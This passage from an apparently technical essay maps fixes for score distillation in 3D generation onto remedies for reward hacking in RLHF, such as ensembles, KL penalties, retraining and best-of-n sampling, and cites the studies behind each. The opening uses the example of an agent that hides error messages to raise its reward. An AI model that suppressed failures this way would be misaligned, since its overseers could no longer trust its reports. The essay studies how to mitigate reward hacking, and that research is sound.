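$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.10} = 0.875$$

and an error a reward of 0. The agent's average reward is then 0.70, which matches its success rate. If it learns to suppress every error message, the average rises to 0.875, although it succeeds no more often than before.

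If the rater finds out that errors are being hidden and lowers the reward for a clean log to 0.70, hiding every error still earns more on average (0.70) than leaving errors visible ($0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.56$). Like the critic that assigned accurate probabilities to single photographs of dogs, this rater makes no mistake about what is visible, so better labels of the same kind wouldn't help. It would help to show the rater whether the software actually runs.

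In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as compression. An evaluator gives many different behaviors the same score, so it may be unable to distinguish a valid proof from an invented argument that ends with the same answer. Optimization then favors whichever is easier to produce.

Evaluators can still be unreliable when they are given the whole attempt. The robot evaluator Robometer received frames from throughout the attempt and barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. The reward models in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* also received whole trajectories, and their scores changed with the wording of the instruction.

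None of these trials isolates the effect of a wider view in reinforcement learning, whereas MVDream compared critics trained on one, two and four views with the same settings. The fix probably carries over to tasks whose quality depends on how the parts fit together, but the evaluator must receive the relevant evidence and be able to interpret it.

### A second model and a retrained reward model

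Retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers has little in common with VSD beyond updating a model on current outputs. VSD's second model learns what the current renders look like, but it gets no new information about which ones are good. That information comes from the critic, which stays frozen. Retraining a reward model, by contrast, adds new judgments about the policy's current answers.

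The true counterpart of VSD's second model is the entropy term inside the KL penalty, which is already part of the standard method. This term depends on the policy's own output probabilities. A language model can compute these exactly for any answer it writes, so it doesn't need another network to estimate them.

Retraining has good evidence of its own. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested it over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In each round, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

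In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample from every round. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

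The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth round, and by then its answers varied too little for further training to help. Mixing the old and new weights let the policy recover on average, though more slowly, but the most badly overoptimized runs didn't recover.

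Other methods come closer to VSD because they train a corrective network against the optimizer's output. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) freezes the reward model and trains a "Hacker" policy to exploit it. An "Auditor" network learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activations, then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during the real training run. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to give lower scores to answers selected by rejection sampling, where a policy draws several answers and the ones with high rewards are kept.

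Both methods can catch exploits that the networks involved can distinguish from good answers. They can't supply a missing standard of quality, just as VSD couldn't supply the missing back view of a dog. Wang and colleagues also warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. For example, retraining on labels from the rater who sees only logs wouldn't teach the reward model to detect hidden failures. Retraining works if the new judgments contain information that the old reward model lacked, and it works best when done from scratch on all the data.

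### Entropy across views and bonuses for diversity

Entropic score distillation rewards differences between views of the same object. Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning instead reward a policy for giving varied answers to the same prompt. They therefore address the low diversity of SDS, but have no direct effect on a fault within one output, such as a repeated face. A closer counterpart to entropic score distillation would reward variety among the parts of a single answer, which isn't always desirable.

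Loss of variety is a serious problem in language models. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per task. The post-trained models usually did better on a single attempt, but in 36 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs they gained less from repeated attempts than the base models did.

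The largest Gemma 4 model tested shows the pattern clearly on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved some of the time | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks, but the share of tasks it never solved also more than tripled. We can't attribute all of this to reinforcement learning, since developers don't fully disclose their training methods and supervised training can also narrow a model's behavior. The base models also used a simple prompt and more forgiving function-calling tools, which helped them but hurt the post-trained models.

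Oh and colleagues' remedy is to have the policy sample more randomly during training on prompts that seem hard and less randomly on easy ones, so that more groups of attempts contain both successes and failures to learn from. Compared with a fixed amount of randomness, this raised single-attempt accuracy and solved more tasks over repeated attempts in two agent environments.

Simply adding a bonus for exploration can fail. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) studies methods that train a reward model to be optimistic by raising the best value that a KL-regularized policy could achieve. The hope is that rewards will rise for answers that nobody has tried, but the paper proves that this can fail. The formula for that value shows why:

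$$V = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(a)/\beta}\big], \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial r(a)} = \pi^*(a)$$

Raising the reward of an answer increases $V$ in proportion to how often the optimal policy already gives that answer. The bonus therefore mostly affects the rewards of common answers and has almost no effect on those of rare ones.

Encouraging variety carries over as a treatment for low diversity, provided that the method reaches answers the policy would otherwise abandon.

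### Several critics

When Fei and colleagues added a single-view critic's corrections to those of a multi-view critic, a few repeated parts came back. An ensemble of reward models can combine its scores more cautiously than by adding them.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seeds, and compared three rules. The first takes the average score. The other two are conservative:

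$$\min_i r_i(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar r(a) - \lambda\,\text{Var}_i\big[r_i(a)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average. The minimum prevents one overenthusiastic model from deciding the result, and the variance term penalizes disagreement.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, both conservative rules prevented overoptimization. With a quarter of the labels wrong, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model, though using the plain average still led to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, one twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, and it barely reduced performance.

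Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. On ordinary test data all 25 had similar accuracy, but models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with the largest models gave these win rates against the starting policy:

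| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that share a pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Even the more diverse ensemble missed some flaws. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error. All five members rewarded these habits, so a conservative rule had no disagreement to penalize.

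If five critics each overrate a bad answer with probability 0.1 and their errors are independent, all five overrate it only once in 100,000 cases, so taking the lowest score helps. If they share the same error, all five overrate it once in ten cases, as often as a single critic would, and taking the lowest score doesn't help.

Two methods from 2024 require less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* attaches several small output layers to one shared network and takes the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing so much of the network makes shared errors more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues,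 2026) represents a reward as a sum of a few non-negative factors with estimated uncertainty, and reports less overoptimization and better results on unfamiliar data.

Weight averaging merges several reward models into one network by averaging their parameters, so it takes no more computation to use than a single model. In Wolf and colleagues' trial, neither weight averaging nor averaging the models' scores clearly beat the newest reward model when the networks had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, ensembles improved a lot and performed almost as well as training on all the data. The reward models came from successive rounds and were trained on different answers, so this isn't a direct test of ordinary ensembles.

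InfoRM also beat both ensembles and weight averaging in most of Miao and colleagues' 2024 comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won on helpfulness by 43.1% to 23.8% against an ensemble and by 41.1% to 25.5% against a weight-averaged model. On AlpacaFarm, a more varied set of instructions, it led weight averaging by only 30.3% to 29.2%. Adding InfoRM's bottleneck to either method improved that method's results, so the approaches can complement each other.

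This pair has some of the clearest evidence in reinforcement learning. Using several critics helps when they make different mistakes, while adding copies of the same critic helps much less. A developer can make different mistakes more likely by varying the critics' pretraining, data or inputs.

### Sampling instead of optimizing

In 3D, much of the field returned to direct sampling once developers had enough objects to train a generator. Language models already generate by sampling, and the nearest counterpart of an optimizer-free method is best-of-n sampling, but it still uses a learned critic to choose the answer. Training on more examples of good answers, without a reward model, would be closer to the change in 3D.

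Selecting the best of several answers limits how far the critic's errors can move the result. Choosing from 64 answers shifts the output distribution about 3.2 nats of KL divergence from the original policy, and choosing from 12,500 shifts it only 8.4. Eisenstein and colleagues saw explicit reward hacking in reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further. Under selection, they found that ensembles of every kind did at least as well as single models. But Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with best-of-n sampling too, so the limit doesn't guarantee safety.

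Heavy-tailed errors are also less dangerous in best-of-$n$ sampling. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gain from taking the best of $n$ answers grows at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where a smaller $\theta$ means a heavier tail. Selection depends only on how the rewards rank the answers. The transformation that made their KL-regularized runs collapse never changed which answer had the highest reward, so it would not have affected best-of-$n$ sampling.

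In Oh and colleagues' study, the Gemma base model solved 87.6% of WebShop tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56.0% for the post-trained version. Users can benefit from this only if they can recognize the successful attempt. Repeated sampling is therefore very attractive when there is a reliable check, such as a test that the right item is in the basket. With a learned judge, the judge's quality again limits the result.

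In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues from economic theory that keeping preferences out of training also preserves flexibility when objectives may change later, as long as users can apply their preferences well afterwards.

Selecting the best of many answers takes a lot of compute at the time of use, so developers often train a model to imitate the selected answers. One round of this is a modest amount of optimization, but repeated rounds can add up to a lot. If the model reproduces the selected answers perfectly, the number of answers it effectively selects from multiplies with each round. The best of 10 answers from a policy that already gives the best of 10 is the best of 100. After five rounds, the policy matches selection from 100,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 10.5 nats from the original policy.

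Direct selection carries over to reinforcement learning as long as the total amount of selection stays small or the final check is reliable. Selecting repeatedly with the same frozen critic amounts to optimizing against it.

### The verdicts together

The table lists KL penalties and early stopping separately, because they depend on different conditions.

| Score distillation fix | Fault it addresses | Counterpart in reinforcement learning | Main evidence | Verdict and condition |
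|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower guidance weight | Garish colour | KL penalty | Kwa and colleagues' proof; trials by Coste and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues | Carries over as a limit on damage, if errors are light-tailed or rewards bounded |
| Shorter runs | Garish colour that builds up | Early stopping | *EvalStop* | Carries over, if a trusted score falls when the fault appears |
| Noise that suits the picture | Blur and garish colour | Consistency across paraphrases; noisy internal representations | *reWordBench*; *InfoRM* | Carries over in part, if the noise disturbs the exploited feature |
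| Multi-view critic | Repeated faces | Evaluator that sees the whole attempt | Strong in 3D; no isolating trial in reinforcement learning | Probably carries over to long tasks, if the evaluator can interpret what it sees |
| Second model of the renders (VSD) | Poor surfaces | Reward model retrained on new answers | Wolf and colleagues | Verbal match; retraining works separately, if it adds new judgments |
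| Entropy across views | Repeated faces | Entropy and diversity bonuses | Oh and colleagues; *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* | Treats a different fault, low diversity, if it reaches rare answers |
| Two critics together | Lost realism | Ensembles and weight averaging | Coste and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues | Carries over, if the critics make different mistakes |
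| Direct 3D generation | Faults of optimizing each object | Best-of-n; training on selected answers | Eisenstein and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Carries over in part, if total selection stays small or the check is reliable |
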